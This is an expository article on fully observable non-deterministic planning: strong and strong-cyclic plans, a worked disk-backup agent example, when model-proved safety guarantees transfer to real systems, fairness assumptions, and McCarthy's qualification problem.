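# Planning guarantees that hold only relative to an incomplete outcome model

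## Plans for actions with several possible outcomes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance what an agent should do to reach a goal. A program called a planner searches for a plan using a domain model, which is a formal description of the facts that can be true, the actions available to the agent, the conditions each action needs, and the results each action can have. For some kinds of plan, the planner can also prove that the agent will reach the goal however the actions turn out, or that a particular harm will never occur. The proof covers only the results in the model. Real actions sometimes have results that the model omits, so the proof's reliability depends on how well the model fits the world, which planning within the model cannot determine.

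Classical planning, the simplest form, assumes that every action has exactly one result in any given state. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, call this assumption unrealistic but often convenient. A designer can model only the nominal case, in which nothing fails, and rely on a monitor to detect failures during execution and trigger replanning. Other actions have no nominal case. A thrown die can land six ways, and a customer can choose to make an online payment by cash, card or bank transfer. The model has to list several results for such actions, which makes planning harder to define and to compute. This setting is usually called fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning. It is non-deterministic because the model does not fix which result will occur, and fully observable because the agent can see which state it has reached after each action.

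### States, actions and outcome lists

A state variable is a fact that the model can represent as true or false. A state fixes a value for every variable, so three variables give eight states. Pereira, Fuggitti and De Giacomo (2021), in *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, build their states from sets of such facts. A common shorthand lists only the facts that are true in a state and treats all others as false. If two situations differ only in a feature that has no variable, the model represents them as the same state and the planner cannot distinguish them.

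An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and one or more alternative effects. Ghallab and colleagues write γ(s, a) for the set of states that can result from taking action a in state s. If the set is empty, the action is not applicable in s; otherwise, the set is the action's outcome list in that state. They define a planning domain as the triple (S, A, γ), where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. Anything a planner proves about what an action can do is therefore a statement about γ.

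Their example is a harbour where an item comes off a ship and has to reach a gate. The action "park" has three outcomes: the item ends up in parking area 1, in parking area 2, or in a transit area because neither has room. The model lists all three because other operators are parking their own items and the agent cannot predict what they will do, not because parking is inherently random. The list can also vary with the state. For example, "deliver" has three outcomes from parking area 1 and two from parking area 2.

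*Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models* (Nau, 2019), a set of lecture slides for the same textbook, gives three reasons why an action may have more than one outcome: unintended outcomes, exogenous events (changes in the world that the agent's own action did not cause) and inherent uncertainty. Nau also notes that if an action can produce any combination of k separate effects, its list of outcomes needs 2^k entries. Ten independent side effects therefore require 1,024 entries. More compact encodings can reduce the planner's work, but someone still has to identify the ten side effects.

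### Policies and executions

A plan can be a simple sequence of actions if each action has only one outcome, but if actions can have several, the agent needs to know what to do after each outcome. The plan then becomes a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state the agent may reach. (In this setting, "plan" and "policy" are interchangeable.) To run a policy, the agent observes the current state, takes the action for that state, and repeats until it reaches a state for which the policy has no action. One such run is called an execution. The goal is a set of states, usually those that satisfy some formula, and an execution succeeds if it ends in one of them.

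Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has to drive two legs and may get a flat tyre on the first. There is a spare at the halfway point, so their policy is to drive the first leg, change the tyre if it is flat, and then drive the second. The policy has two possible executions, (drive, drive) and (drive, change the tyre, drive).

A policy needs only one good action per state because the agent chooses what to do, but it has to handle every listed outcome of that action because the agent can't choose which one occurs. Nau therefore represents the search space as a graph with "or" branches for the agent's choices and "and" branches for the outcomes.

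### Strong and strong-cyclic plans

In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) grade plans by the strength of their guarantee. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal. A strong plan reaches it under every combination of outcomes. A strong-cyclic plan works by trial and error. Its execution always has a possibility of ending, and if it ends, it ends at the goal.

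Baral, Eiter and Zhao, in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning*, restate these definitions in terms of a graph. Its nodes are the states that the policy can reach from the initial state, and its arrows are the outcomes of the policy's actions. A node with no outgoing arrow is terminal. The policy is a strong plan if the graph has no cycles and every terminal state is a goal state. It is a strong-cyclic plan if every terminal state is a goal state and every node has a path to at least one terminal state. Because a strong plan's graph has no cycles, no execution takes more steps than the longest path in the graph.

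All of these grades occur in the harbour. A policy that covers only unloading, parking, and delivery from parking area 1 is weak, because an item that lands in parking area 2 stays there. The policy becomes strong-cyclic if the agent also fetches the item back from parking area 2 to park it again, and moves items on from the transit areas. An item could then move between the quay and the parking area indefinitely, but it is never stuck. If, instead of fetching items back, the agent also delivers from parking area 2 and moves items on from the transit area behind it, no state can recur. That policy is a strong plan, and it gets the item to a gate in at most five actions.

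The claim that a strong-cyclic plan eventually reaches the goal assumes fairness, which different papers state differently. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) assumes that every outcome in a given state occurs infinitely often. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) requires each outcome to have a non-zero probability. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) uses one definition for both strong-cyclic and strong plans. A policy is a solution if all its fair executions reach the goal, and strong plans are the case in which every execution counts as fair. Pereira and colleagues match strong-cyclic plans to an environment that behaves stochastically and strong plans to one that behaves as an adversary. Even an adversary that chooses the worst outcome every time can choose only from the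 outcomes listed in the model.

In their textbook, Ghallab and colleagues call a plan a "safe solution" if the goal always stays reachable. Safe solutions are either acyclic (the strong plans) or cyclic (the strong-cyclic plans that contain a loop). The term can mislead, because a safe solution may pass through a disastrous state as long as a path leads from that state to the goal. Avoiding harm is a separate requirement that needs its own formula.

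A planner can find strong plans by working backwards from the goal. In Baral and colleagues' version, every goal state counts as solved, and any other state counts as solved once it has an action whose outcomes are all already solved. If the initial state becomes solved, the actions found along the way make up a strong plan. If the rule stops producing new states before that, no strong plan exists. The search takes time linear in the number of states and transitions. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) runs a similar backward search over whole sets of states. When its strong-cyclic variant can't add any more states this way, it also accepts actions that can lead into the solved set but may not. Cimatti and colleagues prove that their own algorithms are correct, meaning that the plans have the stated properties in the model, and complete,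 meaning that the algorithm finds a plan whenever the model admits one.

### A backup agent

Readers can check a whole proof by hand in a smaller domain, in which a software agent must free disk space without losing a file. The agent's model has three state variables: *orig* (the original file exists), *copy* (a copy exists) and *fail* (the agent has reported a failure). Only *orig* is true at the start. The agent has two actions.

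| Action | Precondition | Outcome list |
|---|---|---|
| backup | *orig* | *copy* becomes true, or *fail* becomes true |
| delete original | *copy* | *orig* becomes false |

The goal is to hold a copy with the original deleted, or else to have reported failure: (*copy* and not *orig*) or *fail*. The harm condition, the formula for the states that the agent must never enter, is: not *orig* and not *copy*. The plan is to back up; if that yields a copy, delete the original; if it fails, stop. Written as a policy, with every state it can reach:

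| State | True facts | Action under the plan | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | *orig* | backup | s1 or s2 |
| s1 | *orig*, *copy* | delete original | s3 |
| s2 | *orig*, *fail* | none (stop) | |
| s3 | *copy* | none (stop) | |

If the backup succeeds, the agent goes from s0 to s1, where the precondition of "delete original" holds, and deleting the original takes it to s3. A copy exists and the original is gone, so s3 is a goal state. If the backup fails, the agent goes from s0 to s2 and stops. *Fail* is true in s2, so s2 is a goal state too. The plan is strong because the graph has no cycle, its longest path has two steps, and both of its terminal states satisfy the goal.

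The backward rule gives the same answer and shows where the proof uses the outcome list. Of the eight states that three variables allow, five satisfy the goal: the four in which *fail* is true, and s3. State s1 counts as solved next, because deleting the original there leads only to s3. Then s0 counts as solved, because both listed outcomes of "backup", s1 and s2, are already solved. If the list had contained a third outcome, the rule would have required that outcome to be solved too before allowing "backup" at s0.

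The rule never reaches the one remaining state, in which all three variables are false. In that state, the file is gone, there is no copy, and neither action is applicable.

Harm must be checked separately because, in this model, meeting the goal does not rule it out. Two of the eight states satisfy the harm condition: the one just described and the one in which only *fail* is true. The second is also a goal state, so an agent that lost the file and reported a failure would have met its goal. The plan enters neither state. *Orig* is true in s0, s1 and s2, and *copy* is true in s3, so at least one version of the file exists in all four reachable states.

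In this model, the agent can take its two actions from s0 in any order, as often as their preconditions permit, and still have the file somewhere. Only "Delete original" makes *orig* false, it requires *copy*, and no listed outcome of either action makes *copy* false.

The example needs a strong-cyclic plan if reporting failure no longer counts as success and the agent has to end with a copy and no original. The agent can then no longer stop in state s2, and the natural plan is to repeat the backup until it works. Each attempt either produces a copy or leaves the agent where it was, so the graph has a loop, and no strong plan exists for the new goal. Whether the agent ever finishes depends on fairness. Every attempt fails on a disk with no room for a second copy, and an agent sent to free disk space may well be working on such a disk.

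### What the backup model omits

Listing several outcomes for an action makes a model more realistic but not complete. Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples leave some outcomes out: a die can roll off the board and under the table, a coin can land on its edge, and the operating system that hosts a web service can break. The backup model has similar gaps. Three matter here, and they affect the proof in different ways.

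An interrupted backup can destroy the original and leave no copy, for example if the tool moves the data piece by piece and loses power halfway. The model lists two outcomes for "Backup", and *orig* stays true in both, so it omits this case.

A backup can also write only part of the file and still register as a success. The agent then observes *orig* and *copy*, exactly as in s1. The model has a variable for whether a copy exists but none for whether it is complete.

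The last gap can arise even when both of the agent's actions work correctly. A scheduled cleanup job outside the agent's control removes the copy after the backup finishes and before the agent deletes the original. In the model, only the agent's two actions change anything, and neither can make *copy* false.

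## When a guarantee proved in the model holds in the real system

The proof for the backup plan applies to a real disk only if the disk behaves in a way allowed by γ, the model's outcome lists. Engineers who verify the control software of physical machines face the same problem, which *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) divides into showing that the controller works in the model and showing that the model fits the machine. For planning, "fits" has an exact meaning, and the requirement is weak enough that a model can be wrong about most of the world and still support a true guarantee.

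### The transfer result

Suppose for now that real states and model states are the same things, so that the three variables of the backup model describe the disk completely. Write R(s, a) for the set of states in which the agent can really find itself, at its next observation, after taking action a in state s. This set includes the effects of anything else that happens in the meantime. The plan is a policy π, and it starts in s0 both in the model and in reality. Three premises are then enough:

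- Coverage: in every state s that the plan can reach in the model, R(s, π(s)) is a subset of γ(s, π(s)). In words, every real result of the chosen action is on its outcome list.
- Executability: in each of those states the agent can in fact carry out π(s), and the action comes to an end.
- Correct reading: the agent is right about which state it is in when it chooses an action and starts it.

We can prove by induction on the number of steps that every real execution is also an execution of the plan in the model. After zero steps the two match because both start in s0. Suppose the first n steps match a model execution that ends in state s. If the plan has no action for s, both executions stop there. Otherwise the agent reads s correctly and chooses π(s), executability lets it complete the action, and it reaches some state s′ in R(s, π(s)). By coverage, s′ is also in γ(s, π(s)), so the same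 step is possible in the model and the first n + 1 steps match as well.

Anything the planner proved about all model executions is now true of all real executions. Every model execution of a strong plan ends in a goal state within some fixed number k of steps, so every real execution does too. If no model execution enters a state that satisfies the harm condition, no real execution does.

A guarantee that the agent avoids harm does not require its actions to be executable, as long as a failed attempt changes nothing. An agent that cannot carry out its next action stays in a state already proved safe, but it may never reach its goal.

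### Real states and model states

A real disk has far more than eight states, so the realistic version of the result uses a map h from real states to model states. For the backup agent, h takes the entire contents of the disk and returns the truth values of *orig*, *copy* and *fail*. In a real state x, the agent takes the action that the plan assigns to h(x). Coverage now requires that whenever this action can lead from x to x′, h(x′) is on the action's outcome list in h(x). This must hold for every real state that can arise during the plan. For example, h may map both a half-full disk and a failing disk to s0, and the outcome list for "backup" in s0 must then cover what the action does on either disk.

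The only change needed in the induction and its conclusion is to replace "the agent is in s" with "h maps the real state to s". *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives the corresponding result for controllers that must keep a system inside a safe set. The controller keeps the real system in states that the map sends to safe model states.

One way to get coverage is to construct the model from the problems it describes. In *Generalized Planning*, Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) start from a family of concrete problems and group their states by what the agent can observe. An abstract action may lead from one observation to another exactly when some concrete transition does. In their example, the agent has to bring a counter X down to zero using an action "Dec" that subtracts one, but it can see only whether X is zero. The abstract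 problem has two states, and when X is positive, "Dec" may leave it positive or make it zero. A counter that starts at 5 is deterministic, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the abstraction. Bonet and colleagues prove that every concrete execution maps onto an abstract one, which is the induction above with coverage guaranteed by the construction.

A map also assumes that each real state yields one reading, but sensors can give different readings of the same state. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, allow several readings per state and require coverage to hold for each. Their condition follows a principle from component design, "accepting more inputs and generating fewer outputs". The real system must accept every action the model permits (executability) and produce no result the model lacks (coverage). They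 prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the controller to run on the real system when the only thing between them is a device that turns measurements into model states.

They test the method on a vehicle that has to find a path and on an aircraft that has to land. In both cases they compute the model from a mathematical description of the system, so they establish that the model covers the behavior the equations describe. Whether the equations cover the behavior of a particular aircraft is a separate question.

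Executability becomes a substantial assumption when one action in the model stands for a whole program, because a program can block halfway or run forever. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, consider a car that may get a flat tyre on any leg of its route. Their abstract model has a single action for driving a leg and changing the tyre if it is flat and a spare is at hand. In the detailed model, these are separate steps of a small program. They prove that a strong plan in the abstract model yields a strong plan in the detailed one, provided that the models match and the agent always has a way to finish each abstract action however the environment responds. The agent does not have to control the action's outcome, such as whether the tyre goes flat.

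### Coverage along the plan's path

The induction uses coverage only for the action that the plan takes in each state it can reach. The backup model has eight pairs of a state and an applicable action: "backup" in the four states where *orig* is true, and "delete original" in the four where *copy* is true. The plan uses only two of them, "backup" in s0 and "delete original" in s1. The guarantee would still hold even if the outcome lists for the other six were wrong.

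This is less reassuring than it looks, because dangerous omissions tend to end up on the plan's path. The backward rule of the previous section accepts an action once all of its listed outcomes are solved, so leaving a bad outcome off the list makes the action easier to accept. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot in a corridor that can walk one cell at a time or run to its destination in a single action. In the most idealised of the paper's three models, running always works, so a planner that looks for short plans will choose to run. In the least idealised model, running can break the robot, so the planner has chosen the action whose missing outcome is worst.

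Some missing outcomes are harmless. Suppose the backup tool copies the file correctly but also raises a false alarm, so that *orig*, *copy* and *fail* are all true. Neither listed outcome of "backup" leads to this state. The plan has no action for it, so the agent stops there, in a goal state with two versions of the file.

Or suppose that "delete original" sometimes silently does nothing. The list doesn't include this outcome, but the agent stays in s1, where the plan's action is to delete the original again. If the deletion fails once, the agent needs three steps instead of two. If the file is permanently read-only, the agent repeats the deletion forever and never reaches its goal, although the file is never in danger.

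Coverage is sufficient for a guarantee to hold in the real system, but a particular plan's guarantee can hold without it. To rule out harm, it is enough to find a set of states that includes s0 and no harmful state, and to show that every real outcome of the plan's actions keeps the system inside that set. To guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, every real outcome must also bring it closer, or the number of setbacks must be limited.

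*Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) builds on a proposal by Dallal, Neider and Tabuada to add "unmodeled intermittent disturbances" to a game between a controller and its environment, and to find the strategy that withstands as many of them as possible. In finite games, under mild conditions, computing such a strategy takes only a polynomial factor more computation than solving the ordinary game. The term "unmodeled" is slightly misleading, because the designer still has to specify where each disturbance can lead, though not when or how often it occurs. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) leaves guidelines for modelling problems in this way outside its scope.

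### Too many outcomes and too few

If a designer lengthens the outcome lists, the model allows more executions. A plan that is strong against the longer lists is also strong against the shorter ones, because the planner has already checked every execution that the shorter lists allow. Listing results that never happen therefore doesn't invalidate a strong plan's guarantee, but it can mean that no strong plan exists.

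Ciolek and colleagues order their models by the executions that each allows. They prove that, among models with the same variables, actions and preconditions, a more idealised model always amounts to one with fewer outcomes for some of its actions. The corridor robot shows how extra outcomes limit what a plan can guarantee. In the most idealised model, a plan can guarantee that the robot reaches its destination unscratched. In the middle model, any move may scratch the robot, so a plan can guarantee only that it arrives. In the least idealised model, walking may leave the robot where it was and running may break it, and no strong plan reaches the destination. Ciolek and colleagues therefore pair each less idealised model with a more modest goal. In the least idealised one, the robot only has to return to its base unbroken.

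At the extreme, a designer could list all eight states as possible outcomes of both backup actions. Coverage would then hold whatever the disk did. But "backup" could lead to a state with no file, and since it is the only action available at the start, the planner would find no strong plan. Adding a catch-all outcome to one risky action causes a milder form of the same problem.

If the model lists too few outcomes, more plans pass the test, but some of the guarantees proved for them don't hold in the real system. When the lists are too long, the designer learns before anything runs that the planner has found no plan, but when they are too short, the planner returns a plan with a valid proof. Nothing in the output distinguishes that plan from one that works in the real system.

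### Outcomes that retrying waits for

Strong-cyclic plans are an exception to the rule that extra outcomes in the model are harmless. If the model covers every real outcome, a guarantee that the plan never enters a harmful state still holds in the real system, since the planner can check every state the plan reaches, including those inside its loops. But coverage does not ensure that the plan reaches the goal. A loop ends only if some listed outcome eventually occurs, and the real system may be unable to produce that outcome.

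Bonet and colleagues show this with a faulty version of their counter, on which "Dec" adds one instead of subtracting when X equals 5. If X starts at 5 or above and the agent keeps applying "Dec", X eventually alternates between 5 and 6. The abstract problem is the same as for a working counter, and "decrease X while it is positive" is a strong-cyclic solution to it. Coverage also holds. The real execution matches an abstract one, but that abstract execution never ends, and the planner disregarded it under the fairness assumption.

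An earlier theorem by Bonet and Geffner shows that such a policy also solves the concrete problem if all its fair executions there end. *Generalized Planning* replaces this condition with an explicit constraint on whole executions: if the agent decreases X infinitely often and increases it only finitely often, X reaches zero. A policy that solves the abstract problem under this constraint solves every concrete problem that satisfies the constraint. A working counter satisfies it but the faulty one does not, so someone still has to find out which kind the agent has.

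Fairness can also mislead a planner about failures. Ciolek and colleagues warn that if every action is fair, an agent may keep repeating one until it fails, because the failure lets it pursue an easier goal. In the backup model, the agent could do this from s1, where the copy already exists, by backing up repeatedly until *fail* becomes true, which counts as success. This is a valid strong-cyclic plan under fairness, but it never ends if the disk works.

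Assuming fairness for individual actions is therefore better than assuming it for the whole domain. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) makes the fairness assumptions part of the planning problem. One of its examples has four states and only one possible policy, and whether that policy is a solution depends on which actions the designer declares fair.

The stronger of the two definitions of fairness in use gives every outcome a non-zero probability, and the weaker requires only that every outcome recur forever. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, prove that the two are equivalent when the goal is simply to reach some state. They differ for goals about the order of events. In the paper's example, an agent moves between a left, a middle and a right position, and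 from the middle it may go either way. The goal is to be on the left and to be there again two steps later. If chance decides the direction, the agent eventually achieves this with probability one. If the direction strictly alternates, both outcomes recur forever but the agent never achieves the goal. Aminof and colleagues found three published planning algorithms that were presented as handling the weaker kind of fairness but are correct only for the probabilistic kind. For goals about the order of events, a designer therefore has to know which kind of fairness the real system has.

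### The three gaps in the backup model

An interrupted backup violates coverage at the first step. It leaves neither the original nor a complete copy, so all three variables are false. The agent could carry out the action and may read the resulting state correctly, but the outcome is not on the list and the plan cannot recover from it. If the outcome is added to the list, neither a strong nor a strong-cyclic plan exists, because "backup" is the only action available in s0 and can now lead to a state where no action applies. The agent needs a different tool, such as one that leaves the original in place until the copy is complete.

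For the partial copy, the answer depends on what *copy* means. If it means "a file with the right name exists at the target", then the agent reads the state correctly, the outcome is on the list, and all three premises hold. The agent reaches s3 and the harm condition stays false, but the user has lost half a file. The guarantee is true, but it doesn't cover whether the copied file is complete.

Suppose instead that *copy* means "a complete copy exists". The real state after the faulty backup is then s0, since the original exists and a complete copy does not. Coverage fails because the list for "backup" has no outcome in which nothing changes. This alone would do little harm, since an agent that knew it was still in s0 would back up again. But correct reading also fails, because the agent mistakes s0 for s1. It then deletes the original, which a real disk allows because it does not enforce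 the precondition that a complete copy exists.

Run-time checks can miss this error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes monitors that check whether measurements and control decisions agree with the model. Here both agree with it, since s1 is a listed outcome of "backup" and deleting the original is the planned response. The agent would need a better measurement, such as a comparison of the two files.

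Whether the cleanup job makes the plan fail depends on when it runs. If it removes the copy before the agent looks, the agent finds itself back in s0. That outcome is not on the list, but the plan covers the state, so the agent makes another copy. If the job removes the copy after the agent has observed s1 but before the deletion, the file is lost. The designer can treat this as a failure to read the state correctly, because the observation was out of date when the action started. The designer can also count everything between two observations as part of the action's outcome, in which case "delete original" has a real result that its list omits. Either description works, but the designer has to choose one, because otherwise the failure can fall outside both premises.

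None of these omissions violates executability, but a lock on the original file would, leaving the agent stuck in s1 with both versions intact.

### Model gaps, planning errors and unlikely outcomes

A plan can also fail because it was never correct in the model. The algorithms of Cimatti and colleagues come with proofs of correctness, but a program that implements them can have bugs, and people also write policies by hand. Banihashemi and colleagues' tyre example contains a small mistake of this kind. Their strategy for reaching location 13 sends the car only to unvisited locations that have a spare tyre, and their list of locations with a spare does not include location 13. Taken literally, the strategy leaves the car waiting at a location next to 13. Also allowing the car to drive to location 13 fixes the strategy.

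Anyone can find such an error by running the plan against the domain model, without looking at a car. Planning software can automate this check. *MBP*, by Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, describes a planner of the same name that checks plans as well as generating them. This kind of check cannot reveal a missing outcome, because it uses the same outcome lists as the planner. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes a property of the model under stated conditions, from validation, which tests by experiment whether those conditions hold.

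An improbable outcome does not make a guarantee false if the model lists it. If the backup tool reports a failure once in a million runs, the plan still handles that run, because the outcome is on the list. A strong plan's guarantee does not depend on probabilities. A strong-cyclic plan may take a long time when success is improbable: if each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1/1,000, the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average. A weak plan may fail on a listed outcome, as the harbour plan does when an item lands in parking area 2, but the designer could have used the planner to find this out in advance. An unlisted outcome makes the guarantee false even if it is rarer than any of these. How much that matters in practice depends on the outcome's probability, and this kind of model contains no information about it.

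An engineer with a log of the failed run can often tell the cases apart by finding the step where the run went wrong. If the observed result is not on the outcome list, the model is incomplete. If it is on the list but the plan had no adequate response, the plan is at fault. This test also misses the partial copy, because its log reads s0, s1, s3, the same as the log of a successful run.

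## The qualification problem: conditions nobody listed

A designer who knows about the interrupted backup, the partial copy and the cleanup job can include them all in the model, but it will still omit whatever nobody has thought of yet. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described this difficulty in the 1970s and named it the qualification problem. He wrote about conditions rather than outcomes, arguing that no practical list contains every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended result.

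A missing condition and a missing outcome are often the same omission. If a backup needs free disk space but the model omits that precondition, running the backup on a full disk may produce a result that is not on the action's outcome list. *The Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 2001) distinguishes strong qualifications, which make an action impossible, from weak ones, which let the agent act but change the effects. A robot faces a strong qualification if its gripper is stuck and a weak one if the gripper drops the block. Strong qualifications therefore violate the executability premise of the transfer result, and weak ones violate coverage.

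### The boat, the bridge and the potato

McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the rule that if people get into a boat on one shore and propel it to another, they will then be on the other shore. The rule is false for a rowing boat that leaks or has no oars. The designer can add those exceptions, but a critic can always think of another, such as a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk. *Circumscription* (1980) adds that the oars and rowlocks must be unbroken and must fit each other. A rule that included all such conditions would be almost impossible to apply.

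Both papers use a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Saul Amarel had represented each state of the puzzle with three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331, the goal is 000, and a solution takes eleven crossings. Anyone can check the solution within this small domain model. McCarthy asks what justifies reducing the story to these numbers. He imagines a listener who raises possibilities that the story doesn't rule out. The listener first proposes walking to a bridge upstream, and then using a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

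If a planner's model leaves out a bridge over the river, it is missing an action, so the planner may overlook an easier plan, but the plan it finds still works. Leaving out a sea monster is more serious because the model is then missing an outcome, and if there is a monster in the river, the proof that the plan works does not apply.

The best-known example is a car that will not start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith (1988), in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit it to McCarthy and note that the fuel, the battery and the wiring must also be in order. No driver checks all of this before each trip. Thielscher points out that even checking would not guarantee that the car starts, because someone could block the tailpipe while the driver walks to the front door. The same problem occurs when the cleanup job removes a copy after the agent has looked at it.

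### Circumscription

McCarthy proposes saying that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then assuming that nothing does unless the known facts imply otherwise. He calls this reasoning circumscription. It adds the conjecture that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the stated facts.

Let A(P) be the stated facts about a property P, and let Φ be any candidate description of the things that have P. McCarthy defines the circumscription of P in A(P) as the schema

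A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if Φ fits everything stated about P, and everything that satisfies Φ has P, then nothing else has P. Suppose the facts say only that A, B and C are blocks. If Φ means "is A, B or C", the left side is true, and we can conclude that there are no other blocks. That conclusion no longer follows if we add the fact that D is a block. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a proof. Reasoning in which new facts can remove old conclusions is called non-monotonic.

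Suppose the backup agent has been told that a full target disk or a lost connection prevents a backup, and it knows that the disk has room and the connection is up. By circumscribing "prevents", it concludes that nothing prevents the backup and that the backup will therefore produce a copy. Then the agent learns that another program has locked the file and that a lock also prevents a backup. It has to withdraw its conclusion, along with any plan that relied on it. The agent had reasoned correctly from the assumption that its list of obstacles was complete.

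In McCarthy's example of a program that has to move a block, the facts list three obstacles: one of the objects isn't a block, something is on top of one of them, or the block is too heavy. He writes that whether these are the only obstacles depends on how good the program was at finding the relevant facts. In a river-crossing puzzle, circumscription can work as a rule of inference because, by convention, nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or implies, but a person at a real river would treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis.

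A planner that treats its outcome lists as complete is applying a convention from puzzles, that nothing unstated matters, to a real disk. Its proof is valid within the model, but it only assumes by default that the model omits nothing relevant. The claim that the agent won't lose the file depends on both the proof and this assumption, so new facts can overturn the claim while the proof remains valid.

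McCarthy objects to the alternative of giving the bridge and the sea monster low probabilities, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of these possibilities at all. Probabilities have to be defined over a set of cases, and the troublesome cases are the ones nobody has included.

McCarthy also describes a case that circumscription handles badly. Someone wants to cross a railway line, and crossing is unsafe if a train *may* be coming. It would be reckless to assume that there is no train unless the facts imply one. But a default assumption that there is a train would lead someone who wants to catch it to conclude that it had already arrived and give up. He suggests circumscribing "safe to cross" instead, so that crossing counts as unsafe unless the facts imply that it is safe, but he doubts that this is fully satisfactory. "Nothing abnormal is happening" is a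 reasonable default when a wrong guess means a wasted walk to the boat, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee against harm, because the harm often occurs in the abnormal case.

### Later treatments and their objections

Defaults can also produce the wrong conclusion from correct facts. Vladimir Lifschitz found this defect in McCarthy's approach in 1987, and Thielscher illustrates it with a robot that can glue a block to a table. Gluing needs a block in normal condition, and a glued block can't be moved, which counts as an abnormality. In the expected course of events, the robot glues the block, and the only abnormality is that the block can't be moved afterwards. But there is also only one abnormality if the block was abnormal from the start, because the gluing then fails and causes no abnormality later. A rule that only minimizes abnormalities cannot choose between the two. In Thielscher's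 example, every action is impossible in at least one minimal case, so the robot cannot conclude that anything it tries will work.

His remedy is to take causes into account. Glue causes the later abnormality, but nothing causes the earlier one, so the robot may assume that the earlier one doesn't occur. *Reasoning about Action* (2011), which treats a conclusion as the outcome of competing arguments, handles the potato similarly. When an action fails unexpectedly, the reasoner first withdraws the assumption that nothing would prevent it.

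Ginsberg and Smith object that listing exceptions one by one becomes unmanageable. For example, a block normally can't move to an occupied place. But if a rod connects it to the block already there, both move together and the place becomes free, unless a third block is in the second block's way. Each exception has exceptions of its own. Even without rods, n blocks give n(n − 1) facts about which block cannot move where.

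Their alternative uses general constraints on the world. The program computes the result of an action as if nothing could prevent it, then checks whether the result breaks a constraint. For example, an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, so a car with a potato in its tailpipe won't start. The designer still has to mark which constraints can block which actions. Without that information, the program could equally conclude that starting the engine blows the potato out, as would presumably happen in the exhaust nozzle of a space shuttle.

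Ginsberg and Smith divide the qualification problem into three difficulties: the language may be unable to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and checking them all may take too long. They address only the last two. They also acknowledge that a broken constraint shows that an action is blocked, but not what happens if the agent tries it anyway. Someone who wants to rule out harm needs to know this, because a failed attempt to move a block may damage it.

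Raymond Reiter's 1991 work on describing actions in logic takes a simpler approach, treating an action as possible if and only if certain listed conditions hold. Preconditions in a planner's domain model work the same way. Thielscher illustrates the drawback with an axiom of this form for moving blocks. If a real robot fails even once to move a block when every listed condition holds, the observation contradicts the axiom and makes the theory inconsistent. If the axiom were a default instead, the theory would lose only one conclusion. He also notes that several later authors, including Lin and Reiter in 1994, narrowed the problem to extra preconditions that follow from known constraints. A correct plan must provably satisfy those preconditions, whereas McCarthy's problem concerns conditions that an agent assumes without proof.

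The problem persists. *On Action Theory Change* (2014), which studies how to revise faulty descriptions of actions, calls listing the conditions for executing an action "an incredibly hard task" and does not assume the problem has been solved.

### Catch-all outcomes

Listing outcomes improves on listing preconditions, because a designer can include failure as an outcome without listing its causes. In the backup model, the failure outcome can cover a full disk, a lost connection or a cause nobody has thought of. But the designer must still specify the state that a failure leaves behind, and the backup model omits the state left by an interrupted backup.

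Diagnostic models use a similar device with more success. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes a network for working out why a car does not start. The network includes nine named faults, such as a loose fan belt and an empty tank, and three "leak" events, each of which has a probability and stands for all the unnamed causes of some event. A mechanic already knows that the car won't start and needs to find the cause, whereas a planner starts with a candidate action and has to predict its effects.

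The designer could also leave the effects of "backup" open by letting it lead to any of the eight states over *orig*, *copy* and *fail*, while "delete original" keeps its single listed outcome.

| True facts after "backup" | Goal reached? | Harm condition true? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| *fail* | yes | yes |
| *copy* | yes | no |
| *copy*, *fail* | yes | no |
| *orig* | no | no |
| *orig*, *fail* | yes | no |
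| *orig*, *copy* | no | no |
| *orig*, *copy*, *fail* | yes | no |

Such a list guarantees coverage for "backup" but leaves no strong plan. The harm condition rules out the action altogether, because two of the eight states satisfy it. The only safe policy is to do nothing, which leaves the disk full. Even without the harm condition, there would be no strong-cyclic plan, because the agent has no action available in the state where no facts are true.

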